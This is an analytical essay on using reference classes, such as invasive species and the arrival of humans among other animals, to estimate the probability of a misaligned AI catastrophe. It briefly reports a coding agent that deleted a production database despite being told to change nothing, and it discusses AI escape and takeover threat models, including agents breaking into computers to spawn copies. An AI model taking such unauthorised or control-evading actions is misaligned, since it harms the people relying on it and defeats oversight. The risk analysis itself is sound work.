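# Reference Classes for Estimating the Probability of a Misaligned AI Catastrophe

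## What a reference class is and what has to be estimated

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the case in question. A base rate is the share of those cases in which some event happened, or how often it happened per unit of exposure. Together they give a first estimate of the event's probability, before the forecaster considers the details of the case. Insurers and project planners routinely use this method. Some researchers have tried applying it to a more unusual question, the probability that a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, will cause a catastrophe.

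No misaligned AI has caused a catastrophe yet, so there is no track record for estimating the probability. Experts also disagree. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, quotes the International AI Safety Report that some experts think AI is likely to escape human control within several years, while others think this is implausible. So analysts have borrowed frequencies from things they think resemble a misaligned AI, such as invading species, conquering empires, disloyal employees, rogue traders and dangerous technologies.

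*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023) is probably the most systematic attempt. It gathers six reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work) and gives reasons to trust and distrust each. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough. His combined priors for human extinction by 2070, meaning his probabilities before weighing evidence specific to the case, range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

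Car insurance is a familiar example. Suppose an insurer has the files of 10,000 drivers, 800 of whom made a claim last year. The base rate is 8% per driver per year, and 8% is the sensible first guess for a new customer about whom the insurer knows nothing. The exposure unit, which is what a base rate counts events against, is one driver for one year. The choice of unit matters because dividing the same claims by miles driven would give a different rate, and a more useful one for a customer who drives twice as far as everybody else.

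### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named two ways of making a forecast, the inside view and the outside view. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the foreseeable obstacles. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and looking at how similar cases turned out.

The distinction grew out of an embarrassing forecast that Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that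 he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was similar to the others. The book took eight years and was never used.

Kahneman calls the near-perfect hit a fluke and does not offer it as evidence. He argues that a properly chosen class gives a roughly correct baseline, which the forecaster should use as an anchor and then adjust using what she knows about the particular case. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York, your best guess of her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, your guess should be higher. People tend to skip the baseline. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency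 among decision makers to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which leaves their predictions anchored on plans and scenarios.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran a large forecasting project with online volunteers, gives the same advice for events that look unprecedented. According to *Philip Tetlock’s 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, a summary from Good Judgment, the firm he co-founded, uniqueness is a matter of degree, and good forecasters look for comparison classes even when forecasting the hunt for one particular warlord. They habitually ask, "How often do things of this sort happen in situations of this sort?"

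There is some evidence that using comparison classes improves forecasts. In Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a US intelligence forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015, volunteers who had taken a short training course noted which parts of it they used for each prediction. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, reports that predictions tagged "comparison classes" had an average Brier score (a measure of error, so lower is better) of 0.17, while the next-best tag averaged 0.26. The gap is wide, but the volunteers chose their own methods and may have used comparison classes mainly on questions that had good ones. The questions also mostly concerned geopolitics, months to a year ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research, expert accuracy declined toward chance about five years out.

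*From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association encourages planners to use reference class forecasting alongside their traditional methods. A planner of a new railway, for example, can look up what earlier railways cost. There are no past AI catastrophes, so any base rate must come from a class of something else, and some writers think this defeats the purpose of using a reference class. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes that the term "outside view" has also come to be used more broadly. The sense that matters for borrowed rates is the narrow one, an estimate from a class of similar past cases.

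### One case, many classes

A single case falls under many classes with different rates, so its probability seems to depend on how one describes it. This is called the reference class problem. Suppose a car insurer has a new customer who is 23, lives in a village and works as a nurse. Drivers under 25 claim at 15% a year, villagers at 5% and nurses at 7%, and she belongs to thousands of other classes too. The rates alone don't determine which class the insurer should use.

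*Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) restates a rule proposed by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, which is to use the narrowest class that contains the event and for which adequate statistics exist. Loui's example is a baseball game in which the New York Mets are playing at home, with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. The forecaster knows how often the Mets win at home, and how often they win at home with Gooden pitching, but has no figures that involve Hernandez. So she estimates the Mets' chance of winning from their home games with Gooden pitching.

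A narrow class may have too few members to give adequate statistics. If the insurer's files hold only four village nurses aged 23, none with a claim, their 0% is a less reliable estimate than 15% from a thousand people. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher whose system Loui programmed, gave each class an interval instead of a single figure, and preferred the narrower class unless its interval contained the broader one's. If the interval is 0 to 100% for home games with Gooden and Hernandez and 30 to 50% for all home games, the forecaster uses the figures for all home games.

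Choosing a class is harder when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the Mets win 40 to 80% of home games and 30 to 70% of games in which Hernandez bats. Under Kyburg's rules, the forecaster can use neither class and has to look for another.

An AI system that turned on its operators would be like a predator reaching an island, because it would be a new and capable kind of agent arriving among older ones. It would also be like a bank employee, because somebody had entrusted it with work. Neither class contains the other, and few cases, if any, resemble both, so Reichenbach's rule does not determine which class to use.

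Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem is not limited to accounts of probability based on counting frequencies. He finds a version of it in each of the other main accounts, which treat probability as a share of equally possible outcomes, as logical support, as physical tendency, or as degree of belief. Some variants of these accounts avoid the problem, but he argues that they leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their actions. His remedy is to take conditional probability as basic. There is then one probability of a claim given that the driver is under 25 and another given that she lives in a village, with no unconditional probability behind them to look for. Hájek concedes that this doesn't solve the practical difficulty, since the insurer still has to decide which condition to base the price on.

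An insurer also has the advantage of making predictions about many individuals at once. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem in that situation but cannot solve it for one individual. The probability of an AI catastrophe concerns a single case.

### Four events that estimates run together

Much of the disagreement over these rates comes from people estimating different things. "AI catastrophe" and similar terms refer to at least four different events.

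The smallest is a harmful unauthorised act, in which an AI system causes damage by doing something its users or developers did not permit. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Such events have happened often enough for people to compile lists of them.

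Song and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. This includes AI systems actively undermining the controls on them and people passively ceding control. Other definitions are less strict, such as the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues note that the database incident arguably meets the European definition but fails the stricter one, because regaining control was simple. A count of loss of control incidents could therefore be in the dozens or zero, depending on the definition.

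Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Their three grades are Deviation (some harm, easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion in losses), Bounded loss of control (great damage, hard but possible to contain) and Strict loss of control (maximally severe and permanent, as in extinction). The grading is useful, but it leaves out human disempowerment, which they considered too uncertain.

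Takeover falls within that omission. In a takeover, AI systems gain control of most of the resources or decisions that people now control, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction, the death of all humans, is narrower. Freitas-Groff separates the two, but his takeover figures are mostly shares of resources. A figure of 20% might mean a one-in-five chance that AI controls all resources, or near-certainty that it controls a fifth of them. He acknowledges that his estimate for past inventions takes a different approach, because it is a probability of social transformation.

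Estimating the rate of one of these events from the rate of another requires the probability of each step between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large AI deployment in five produces a harmful unauthorised act, that one such act in 100 leads to loss of control, that one loss of control in ten ends in takeover, and that one takeover in four ends in extinction. The chance of extinction per deployment is then 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1 in 20,000, which is 4,000 times smaller than the initial rate of 0.2. Incident records can help estimate the first factor but contain almost nothing about the other three. The chain also omits a route that a count of unauthorised acts would miss, in which people could hand over one decision after another to AI systems that never disobeyed.

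### From a rate to a probability

Most sources of base rates give a rate per unit, while the question is about many units: many years, many AI systems, many employees. If r is the chance of the event in one unit, the chance that a unit passes without it is 1 − r. The chance that n units all pass without it is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, and so the chance of at least one event is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

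The driver with an 8% chance of a claim each year has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.92^10) of at least one claim in ten years. Adding the yearly chances would give 80% for ten years and 104% for thirteen.

The formula holds only if the units are independent and share the same rate. Drivers have different rates. If half of them never claim and the other half claim at 16%, the base rate is still 8%, but the chance that a randomly chosen driver claims within ten years is about 41%. For AI, the dependence could be far stronger, because copies of one model are identical. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would lead any copy of it to steal data. If someone runs 100 copies, either all of them have the flaw or none do, so the chance of at least one theft is 1%, and in that case all 100 copies would steal data. Treating the copies as independent employees would give 1 −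 0.99^100, or 63%.

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the rate when the event has not occurred. If 1,000 units have passed without the event, any rate above about 0.3% per unit would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record. The record doesn't rule out lower rates, and the upper limit is fairly high when there are few units.

Some counts are too low because part of what happened never came to light. The correction is to divide by the detection rate, the share of actual events that somebody discovers:

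actual events = known events ÷ detection rate.

Suppose a firm caught 12 thefts in 10,000 employee-years, a detected rate of 0.12%. If it catches one theft in three, there were 36 thefts, and the actual rate is 0.36%. The estimated chance of at least one theft in a department over its next 100 employee-years then rises from 11% to 30%. If the firm catches only one theft in ten, the actual rate is 1.2% and the chance is 70%.

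The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which is the least certain number in the calculation because it requires estimating how many cases nobody saw. The rate also varies with the size of the harm, since petty theft is much easier to miss than a firm's collapse. If we multiply the number of known disasters by a factor estimated from petty theft, we will include disasters that never happened.

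### Four questions for a borrowed rate

Readers can assess a base rate in an argument about AI by asking what its compilers counted, what unit they used as the denominator, what the count leaves out, and whether the differences between the counted cases and AI make the rate too high or too low.

The choice of which of the four events above to count matters most, since misconduct and takeover have different rates. It also matters whether the figure is a probability or a share.

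Changing the unit can change an estimate by more than an order of magnitude, even when everything else stays the same. One of Freitas-Groff's classes consists of recognised threats to human survival, such as asteroid strikes and biological warfare. His weighted average probability of extinction from such a threat is about 0.005% over fifty years and about 0.12% each time the threat materialises. Which figure is the better comparison for AI depends on whether one sees advanced AI as a threat that may or may not materialise or as one that already has.

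A count can have gaps because some cases go undetected, or because of selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because the event happened in them. A list of famous bank frauds can show how frauds unfold, but it leaves out the banks where nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to calculate a rate without the number of honest banks.

We also have to estimate how closely an AI system resembles the members of the class. The class's rate is more likely to be too low if the AI would be more capable than those members, and more likely to be too high if developers can test it and switch it off in ways that weren't possible with them. If all the differences point the same way, the rate can still serve as a lower or upper bound, but they often conflict. Freitas-Groff considers whether a class's figures should be too high or too low as benchmarks. He has no strong view about the class he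 gives the most weight, the arrival of newly intelligent species. He leans towards too low because absolute intelligence should matter as well as relative intelligence, but notes that humans may get to design the AI.

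## Invasive species

People have carried thousands of species to places they could not have reached alone. Biologists have recorded how many survived, how many spread and what damage they did, so a comparison with AI can draw on many cases, including failed invasions. Freitas-Groff includes invasive mammals in his class of newly intelligent species, along with humans, apes and other primates. He accepts that an invader may not be more intelligent than the resident species in every respect, but thinks that, like superhuman AI, it suddenly brings capabilities the ecosystem did not have before.

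### The stages of an invasion

The *Thematic Assessment Report on Invasive Alien Species and Their Control* (IPBES, 2023) divides a biological invasion into the stages of transport, introduction, establishment and spread. Suppose a ship carries rats to an island that has none. The rats are introduced if some get ashore, and they are established once their population can sustain itself without new arrivals. They have spread once their descendants occupy land far from the harbour. Harm is a further step that can come long after introduction, and biologists have not documented any from most established alien species.

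Writers disagree about which of these steps makes a species invasive. Jonathan Jeschke, an ecologist who compiled many of the best-known counts, calls a species invasive once it has established itself and spread. IPBES reserves the word for species that have also done documented harm. A claim that 10% of species "become invasive" can therefore refer to spread in one source and damage in another.

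### The tens rule

The most widely quoted estimate is the tens rule, which the ecologist Mark Williamson helped to formulate. Under the rule, as described in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio et al., 2012), about 10% of the species that people transport beyond their native range get into the wild, about 10% of those establish themselves, and about 10% of the established species become invasive. An introduced species, meaning one already in the wild, therefore has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of becoming invasive. Williamson suggested a range of 5 to 20% for each step, which gives a combined chance of 0.25% to 4%.

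Vertebrates succeed far more often than this. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) covers species that people took across the Atlantic in either direction. Only about 5% of native vertebrates were taken across, but about half of those established themselves, and about half of the established species spread. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) extends the count of mammals and birds to the whole world. Multiplying the establishment and spread rates gives the chance that an introduced species does both.

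| Group | Introduced species that establish | Established species that become invasive | Introduced species that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Vertebrates, Europe and North America | about 50% | about 50% | about 25% |
| Mammals, worldwide | 79% | 63% | about 50% |
| Birds, worldwide | 50% | 34% | about 17% |

The figure for mammals is fifty times what the tens rule predicts, and other vertebrates also exceed the rule. Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012), in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*, collected records of 206 successful and 165 failed introductions of amphibians. That is a success rate of about 56%, while the rule predicts 10% for this step.

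Jeschke and colleagues found 74 published tests of the rule, of which only 28% supported it. They counted a test as support if the measured rate fell between 5 and 20%, and as evidence against the rule if it exceeded 25%. Plants and invertebrates fitted the rule better than vertebrates did, but no more than half the tests supported it in any group. Only seven of the 74 tests concerned the step from transport to the wild, which matters a good deal for AI.

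A forecaster who wants a single rate for "invaders" has to choose between 1% for species in general and 50% for mammals. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with adequate statistics doesn't settle the choice, because AI is neither a mammal nor a plant. The case for treating AI as more like a mammal rests on the vague idea that both are clever and mobile.

### What invaders do to the residents

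IPBES's *Messages from the summary for policymakers* reports more than 37,000 established alien species, of which more than 3,500, or nearly one in ten, have documented negative impacts. The share is 6% for plants, 11% for microbes, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates. The vertebrate share is well below the 34 to 63% of established birds and mammals that Jeschke counted as invasive, which suggests that many vertebrates spread without documented harm.

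According to IPBES, invasive species played a part in 60% of recorded global extinctions of plants and animals, and were the only driver that biologists identified in 16%. Both figures are shares of extinctions, so estimating the chance that a newly established species will cause one requires dividing by the number of established species instead. IPBES counts at least 218 invasive species, about 0.6% of the 37,000 established species, that have caused local extinctions, meaning that a native species disappeared from one area and may survive elsewhere.

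The rate differs widely between groups. About 51% of those 218 species are vertebrates and about 15% are plants. IPBES's percentages imply that the records include roughly 3,300 established alien vertebrates and 17,700 established alien plants, so about 3.4% of the vertebrates and 0.2% of the plants have a documented local extinction attributed to them.

Freitas-Groff takes his own extinction rate from a 2004 study of island birds by Tim Blackburn and colleagues. He estimates that each species of mammal predator introduced to an island adds about 0.6 percentage points to the probability that a given bird species there goes extinct, and that each introduced herbivore adds nothing. He also averages some projections of the eventual extinctions attributable to a given invasive mammal and gets about 0.3%. He puts humans in the same class, though they have a far worse record of causing extinctions.

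The 0.6% is a rate per bird species. On an island with 50 native bird species whose fates are independent, one new predator would have about a 25% chance of eliminating at least one of them (1 − 0.994^50). Human extinction from AI would be the loss of one particular resident species, so 0.6% is the relevant figure. The frequency with which invaders eliminate at least one species can be many times higher.

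Freitas-Groff assumes that the mammals in Blackburn's data had been on their islands for about 200 years and caused extinctions at a constant rate. The added probability is then only about 0.03% over the first ten years and 0.15% over the first fifty. But he expects a superhuman AI to act faster than an animal, so he also calculates how long the AI would take to perform as many computations as the mammals did. On that basis, the whole 0.6% falls within the first decade. The two estimates for the first decade differ by a factor of twenty, and he has no data on how fast such an AI would change the world.

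The estimate of zero for herbivores is a problem for the broader argument. One objection to comparing AI with invasive species is that animals drive others extinct through predation, disease and over-harvesting, which may be irrelevant to AI. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all instances of a species expanding into an ecosystem and using it without regard to its neighbours. Herbivores such as goats also do this. If goats and deer add nothing to the extinction risk of birds while cats and stoats add 0.6 points each, the danger comes from particular ways of interacting with the residents, and taking resources is not enough. Herbivores may do some harm that the data were too sparse to show, but a forecaster who uses the rate for predators is assuming that the AI would behave like a predator.

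A rate estimated from two centuries of mammal introductions also can't account for very rare events. Freitas-Groff mentions, for example, that cyanobacteria may have triggered an ancient global freeze and that burrowing worms may have wiped out much of the soft-bodied fauna that preceded them.

### Propagule pressure and copies of an AI

Propagule pressure is the number of individuals introduced. It rises when people release more animals at once or make more releases. In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer tested 20 factors that might explain why some vertebrates succeed as invaders. The two strongest were propagule pressure and human affiliation, which is the tendency of a species to live alongside people.

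*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies of propagule pressure and found a positive effect on establishment in every subset analysed. The clearest measurements came from 11 experimental studies in which researchers varied the number of animals released. Each tenfold increase multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11 (95% interval 7 to 18.5). If ten animals have a 20% chance of founding a population, their odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 0.25. A hundred animals would then have odds of about 2.75, or a 73% chance, and a thousand would have a 97% chance. Most of the change comes between 10 and 100 individuals. Cassey and colleagues conclude that managers who want some confidence of preventing establishment must keep releases down to single figures, though only complete exclusion guarantees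 it.

AI developers run far more than a hundred copies of a model. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) mentions an OpenAI project that used about 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. If a copy counts as an individual, ordinary deployment is already at the flat top of the curve, where more copies make little difference.

Some of the reasons that numbers help animals don't apply to software. A pair of rabbits can die out because a fox finds them or because all their young are male. Copies of an AI don't need mates, and a single copy with enough computing power and access to its own stored weights (the numbers that define the trained model) could start thousands more. A small founding group is therefore less of a handicap for AI than for rabbits. Extra copies still help against bad luck, since an operator who notices one copy and closes its account may miss the others. But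 a hundred rabbits also differ from one another, so some may survive a disease that kills the rest, whereas copies of one model share their flaws. So ten thousand copies are closer to one large release of a single species than to 10,000 separate introductions, and the 25% or 50% would apply to the whole group.

Crawley and Tanaka model what could happen if many misaligned agents worked together. In their model, agents break into computers and use them to run more agents, while defenders shut some agents down and others exhaust their budgets. When agents work separately, doubling their number doubles both additions and losses, so whether the population grows depends only on how capable each agent is. When they pool their discoveries, a larger group succeeds more often, and there can be a critical population size below which a group shrinks and above which it grows, even though the individual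 agents are equally capable in both cases.

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. So testing a small group of agents doesn't show that a large group is safe. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published data on how groups of agents perform at cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents.

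The model is deliberately simple and doesn't show that any current AI population is near such a threshold. It assumes that computers to break into never become scarce, and that defenders shut down the same fraction of agents however many there are. Larger groups might be easier to detect, in which case defenders would shut down a larger fraction as the population grew.

### Applying the rates to AI systems

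Of the researchers who compare AI with invasive species, only Freitas-Groff borrows a rate from past invasions. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which RAND lists among its publications, instead derives three risk indicators from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems and proposes them for assessing AI. The failure of the tens rule doesn't count against these indicators, because they don't depend on how often past introductions succeeded. Their validity for AI depends on whether equations for animals also describe software.

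TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports on a study arguing that evolving AI could be harder to contain than any animal. An AI could redesign itself on purpose and pass improvements on directly, whereas a bacterium depends on chance mutations. If one system learned to escape human control, the others could immediately learn how. On this argument, rates from biology are too low for AI. But the systems would need a channel for sharing what they learn, such as a common memory or a new round of training, and developers currently control many of those channels.

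Applying these rates requires deciding which stage an AI system has reached. An AI would count as introduced if it were running somewhere its developer had not authorised, as established if it could keep running there despite efforts to remove it, and as spreading if it were gaining control of more machines. A model that a company serves from its own data centre is more like an animal that has been transported but is still in an enclosure. The 1%, 25% and 50% rates all apply only after release, so applying them to every new model leaves out the step in which it gets out.

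The tens rule puts the chance of escape at 10%, based on very few tests. If that rate also held for AI, Blackburn's figure for predators would imply a 0.06% chance that a superhuman AI in its developer's data centre causes human extinction, instead of 0.6%. Freitas-Groff uses 0.6%, which in effect assumes that the AI has already escaped.

If several systems escape, the estimate depends heavily on which rate is used. With ten escaped systems and independent outcomes, the chance that at least one would establish itself and spread is about 10% under the tens rule and about 94% at the 25% rate that Jeschke and Strayer found for vertebrates. Independence is doubtful even for animals, since 77% of the 30 tests that Jeschke and colleagues reviewed supported the idea that established invaders make it easier for others to follow. Establishing and spreading is far short of takeover and corresponds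 most closely to loss of control. Only about one in ten established species has done documented harm.

### Where the likeness is weak

According to Cary Institute's *Undesirable Expatriates*, Jeschke and Strayer studied larger vertebrates because people had often introduced them on purpose and kept better records. Accidental introductions that failed, such as an insect that arrived in cargo and soon died, probably went unrecorded. If failures are missing from the denominator, the estimated establishment rates are too high.

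People's care for the animals may not explain why deliberate introductions succeeded more often. In Jeschke and Strayer's analysis of 20 factors, game species were much more likely than other species to be introduced, but tended to be less likely to establish themselves and spread. Jeschke had no worldwide data on propagule pressure, so his worldwide figures can't show how much the number of animals released contributed.

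Even a recorded introduction can be hard to classify as a success or failure. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* describes a release of 35 pairs of starlings around Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892. One early account claimed that the birds had increased remarkably well, but a later writer gave 1943 as the first record of a starling in Oregon, so the release had evidently failed. Starlings are now abundant across the United States, so the species counts as a success there even though the Portland release counts as a failure. The same ambiguity arises with AI, where one could count models, deployments or escapes.

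Recorded rates of harm, by contrast, are probably too low. IPBES thinks that it has undercounted harmful species, and it warns that the damage observed so far can understate future damage, because some impacts appear long after a species is introduced. Multiplying an establishment rate that is too high by a harm rate that is too low partly cancels the errors, but nobody knows by how much.

The most important difference between AI systems and invasive species is that people design AI systems. A developer can train a system, test it in a laboratory, switch it off, and correct a fault in every copy it hosts at the same time. No one had this control over the first rats that reached an island. This is a good reason to think the rates for invasive species are too high for AI.

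Design has not reliably prevented invasions, however. IPBES reports that 91% of the grasses that agribusiness developed for pasture are listed as weeds somewhere in the world, often in the countries that were developing them. Farmers bred domestic pigs to have more young, and where those pigs interbred with wild boar, the offspring were more likely to establish themselves in natural ecosystems. The breeders selected for growth and fertility because these traits are useful on farms, but they unintentionally helped the organisms survive in the wild. AI developers select for competence and persistence at long tasks, which would similarly help a system that was trying to evade their control. The off switch would not work on copies running on machines that the developer cannot reach. The parallel between breeding and AI development is limited, because a grass needs to be a weed in only one place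 to be listed, and farmers sow pasture grass outdoors by the tonne.

AI systems also depend on things that people make and maintain, such as chips, power stations and networks, whereas a rat needs only food and shelter. This dependence may not make AI much easier to control, since human affiliation was one of the two strongest predictors of success in vertebrates. Rats and sparrows do well partly because they live off human buildings and grain stores, which people can't abandon just to get rid of them. Similarly, people could cut off an AI's electricity only by shutting down things they needed themselves. Dependence is a reason to treat extinction differently from takeover, however. An AI that could not yet run power stations without people would lose by killing them all, although it might still gain from controlling them.

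The last difference is in the residents. Island birds may have died out because they had never faced a mammal predator like the ones that arrived, but there is little evidence that islands are easier to invade in general. Jeschke found no significant relationship between invasion success and the size of the island or continent, and only one of the nine tests in Jeschke and colleagues' review supported the claim. There is better evidence that invaders benefit from "novel weapons", which are traits new to the resident community, such as a chemical that the local plants had never encountered. This is close to Freitas-Groff's reason for including invaders. Invaders gained such an advantage in 74% of 23 tests, but all the tests concerned land plants, and support was 25 percentage points lower in the more recent half of them.

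Jeschke and colleagues found that hypotheses about how an invader interacts with its new environment were generally better supported than hypotheses about invaders or environments alone. If that holds for AI, it matters more whether an AI would have abilities that people could not counter than how often newcomers succeed. People resemble the birds in never having lived with an agent more capable than themselves, but they are building the newcomer, can study it before it arrives, and can decide not to release it.

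## The arrival of humans among other species

After humans reached Australia and the Americas, most of the largest animals there died out. Writers on AI often cite this case because human dominance seems to come from intelligence, and an advanced AI might dominate in the same way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a well-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He notes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He argues that if machines came to exceed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would likewise depend on what the machines did.

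The gorilla argument is a claim about dependence and doesn't give the probability of any outcome. Gorillas still exist, and some dependent species have done well. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that Europe's beavers have increased by more than 16,000% since the 1960s and its wolves by more than 1,800%, as people there became more tolerant of them. It also reports that about 47% of living mammals weighing at least 10 kg are vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered. Turning the gorilla argument into a base rate requires counting how many resident species died out.

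### Counting the losses

Freitas-Groff starts with the megafauna, which in most studies means animals heavier than about 45 kg. Half of megafauna species and 67% of genera (groups of closely related species) disappeared between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, after humans arrived. The share of genera can be higher because the surviving genera contain more species on average. Including medium-sized mammals lowers the loss to 34% of species. For mammals of all sizes, he uses a projection from their current conservation status, in which 15.9% of species disappear within a century.

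The losses were almost entirely among large animals. Svenning and colleagues find that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived, while plants, invertebrates and small vertebrates lost very few species. Lister (2011), in *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*, therefore thinks the event is not comparable to the great mass extinctions, one of which eliminated an estimated 90% of species.

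Humans are heavy enough to count as megafauna, but that is a weak reason to prefer the 50% rate to the 15.9% rate. According to Svenning and colleagues, models of hunting predict that large animals suffer most because of their demographic characteristics. Humans also reproduce slowly, but they number about eight billion and live almost everywhere. The choice between the two rates changes the estimate by a factor of about three.

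### Dividing by the apes

These rates all describe the effect of a single species, humans. Freitas-Groff wants to know what usually happens when an intelligent species appears, so he also counts the other great apes, which have sizeable frontal lobes and use tools. As far as he knows, none of them caused another species to go extinct by appearing. He assigns each of them a rate of zero and takes the average. With eight great ape species, the average loss of megafauna species is (50% + 7 × 0%) ÷ 8, or 6.25%. With 450 primate species, it is 50% ÷ 450, or 0.11%.

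He divides the other rates in the same way, using four great ape genera and 72 primate genera where the loss is counted in genera.

| What disappeared or may disappear | Humans alone | Averaged over great apes | Averaged over primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
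| All mammal species, within a century | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The choice between humans alone and all primates changes the estimate 450-fold, although the megafauna evidence is the same in both cases. The highest figure in the table is about 1,900 times the lowest.

Half the megafauna died out after one of the eight ape species arrived, and nothing comparable followed the other seven, so the 6.25% average doesn't describe the effect of any one species. It makes more sense as a one-in-eight chance that the newcomer is of the dominating kind, multiplied by a one-in-two chance that a given resident species then dies out.

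The disagreement is mostly about the first factor. A forecaster who knew only that a newcomer was about as intelligent as some ape could reasonably set it at one in eight. But Freitas-Groff is estimating the risk from superhuman AGI, which by definition surpasses humans at the mental abilities that separate them from gorillas. If those abilities made humans dominant, the first factor should be close to one and the estimate close to 50%.

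One reason to keep the apes in the class is that a class containing only humans has one member, chosen because of what humans did, which is selection on the outcome. Freitas-Groff also sees the class as a test of the theory behind the worry about AI. According to many arguments about AI, an intelligent agent will seek resources and self-preservation whatever its goals, and these arguments should apply to gorillas too. Most intelligent species have not destroyed others, which is some evidence against a general tendency to do so.

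The zeros are not certain either. Svenning and colleagues describe evidence that earlier members of the human lineage may have contributed to extinctions in Africa and Eurasia long before *Homo sapiens*, although other researchers attribute those losses to climate. Freitas-Groff counts only living species to keep very short-lived ones out of the average, but this also excludes every extinct relative of humans. Including those relatives would increase the divisor, but some might also need a figure above zero.

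### Land and other resources

A species can lose most of its territory and still survive, so Freitas-Groff also estimates how much of the available resources an intelligent newcomer takes from others. He intends this as a prior for takeover, by which he means the share of the future's value that a superhuman AI would determine.

His estimate of how much humans have taken depends on which resource he measures. Humans use about 50% of the world's land, or 15% of the Earth's surface. A separate mapping study found that people had modified 14.6% of the land. Humans and their domesticated species make up about 4% of animal biomass, but only 0.016% of all biomass. He also treats the average 69% decline in wildlife populations since 1970 as a sign of what humans have taken. He again divides by the numbers of apes and primates.

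His weighted average for the share that a newcomer eventually controls is 12.0%, compared with 8.9% for the share of species that it eventually drives extinct. One would expect the takeover figure to be higher, because a resident that dies out loses all its resources, but one that loses its resources may survive. This difference can be large. *Homo sapiens* did not eliminate the surviving megafauna, but *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* finds from genetic evidence that 91% of 139 living species declined, and estimates that the total abundance and biomass of megafauna fell by 92 to 95% over the past 50,000 years.

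Freitas-Groff's resource figures include an extrapolation in which humans eventually use 100% of the land. This raises the resource average and accounts for part of the gap between his two averages. He includes it in case land use keeps growing as it has, though he notes that its growth has slowed in recent years.

### From biological years to computation

The megafauna took a long time to disappear. Svenning and colleagues reject the idea of a rapid continent-wide slaughter and note that sites in South America where people killed these animals span about 10,000 years. Anyone forecasting the first ten or fifty years of superhuman AI therefore has to estimate how fast the AI would act compared with prehistoric humans.

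Freitas-Groff uses the same two approaches as for invasive mammals. If AI changes the world at the pace of a biological species, its effect over ten or fifty years is approximately zero, so he multiplies the rates based on humans by zero. He thinks this assumption deserves substantial weight because even a superhuman AI might need considerable time to persuade or kill large numbers of people.

In the other approach, the number of extinctions depends on how much computation the newcomer has performed. He calculates how much computation all human brains had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions, using historical population figures and estimates by Ajeya Cotra, who used the brain's computing power to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. He then uses Cotra's forecasts to estimate the probability that AI will perform at least as much computation soon after becoming superhuman.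 He gets 24.7% for the first ten years and 100% for the first fifty.

For the loss of half the megafauna species, the computation approach gives 50% × 0.247, or about 12%, in the first ten years and 50% within fifty. Dividing by eight apes reduces these to 1.5% and 6.25%. If the two approaches had equal weight, the ape-based estimates would be about 0.8% for ten years and 3.1% for fifty.

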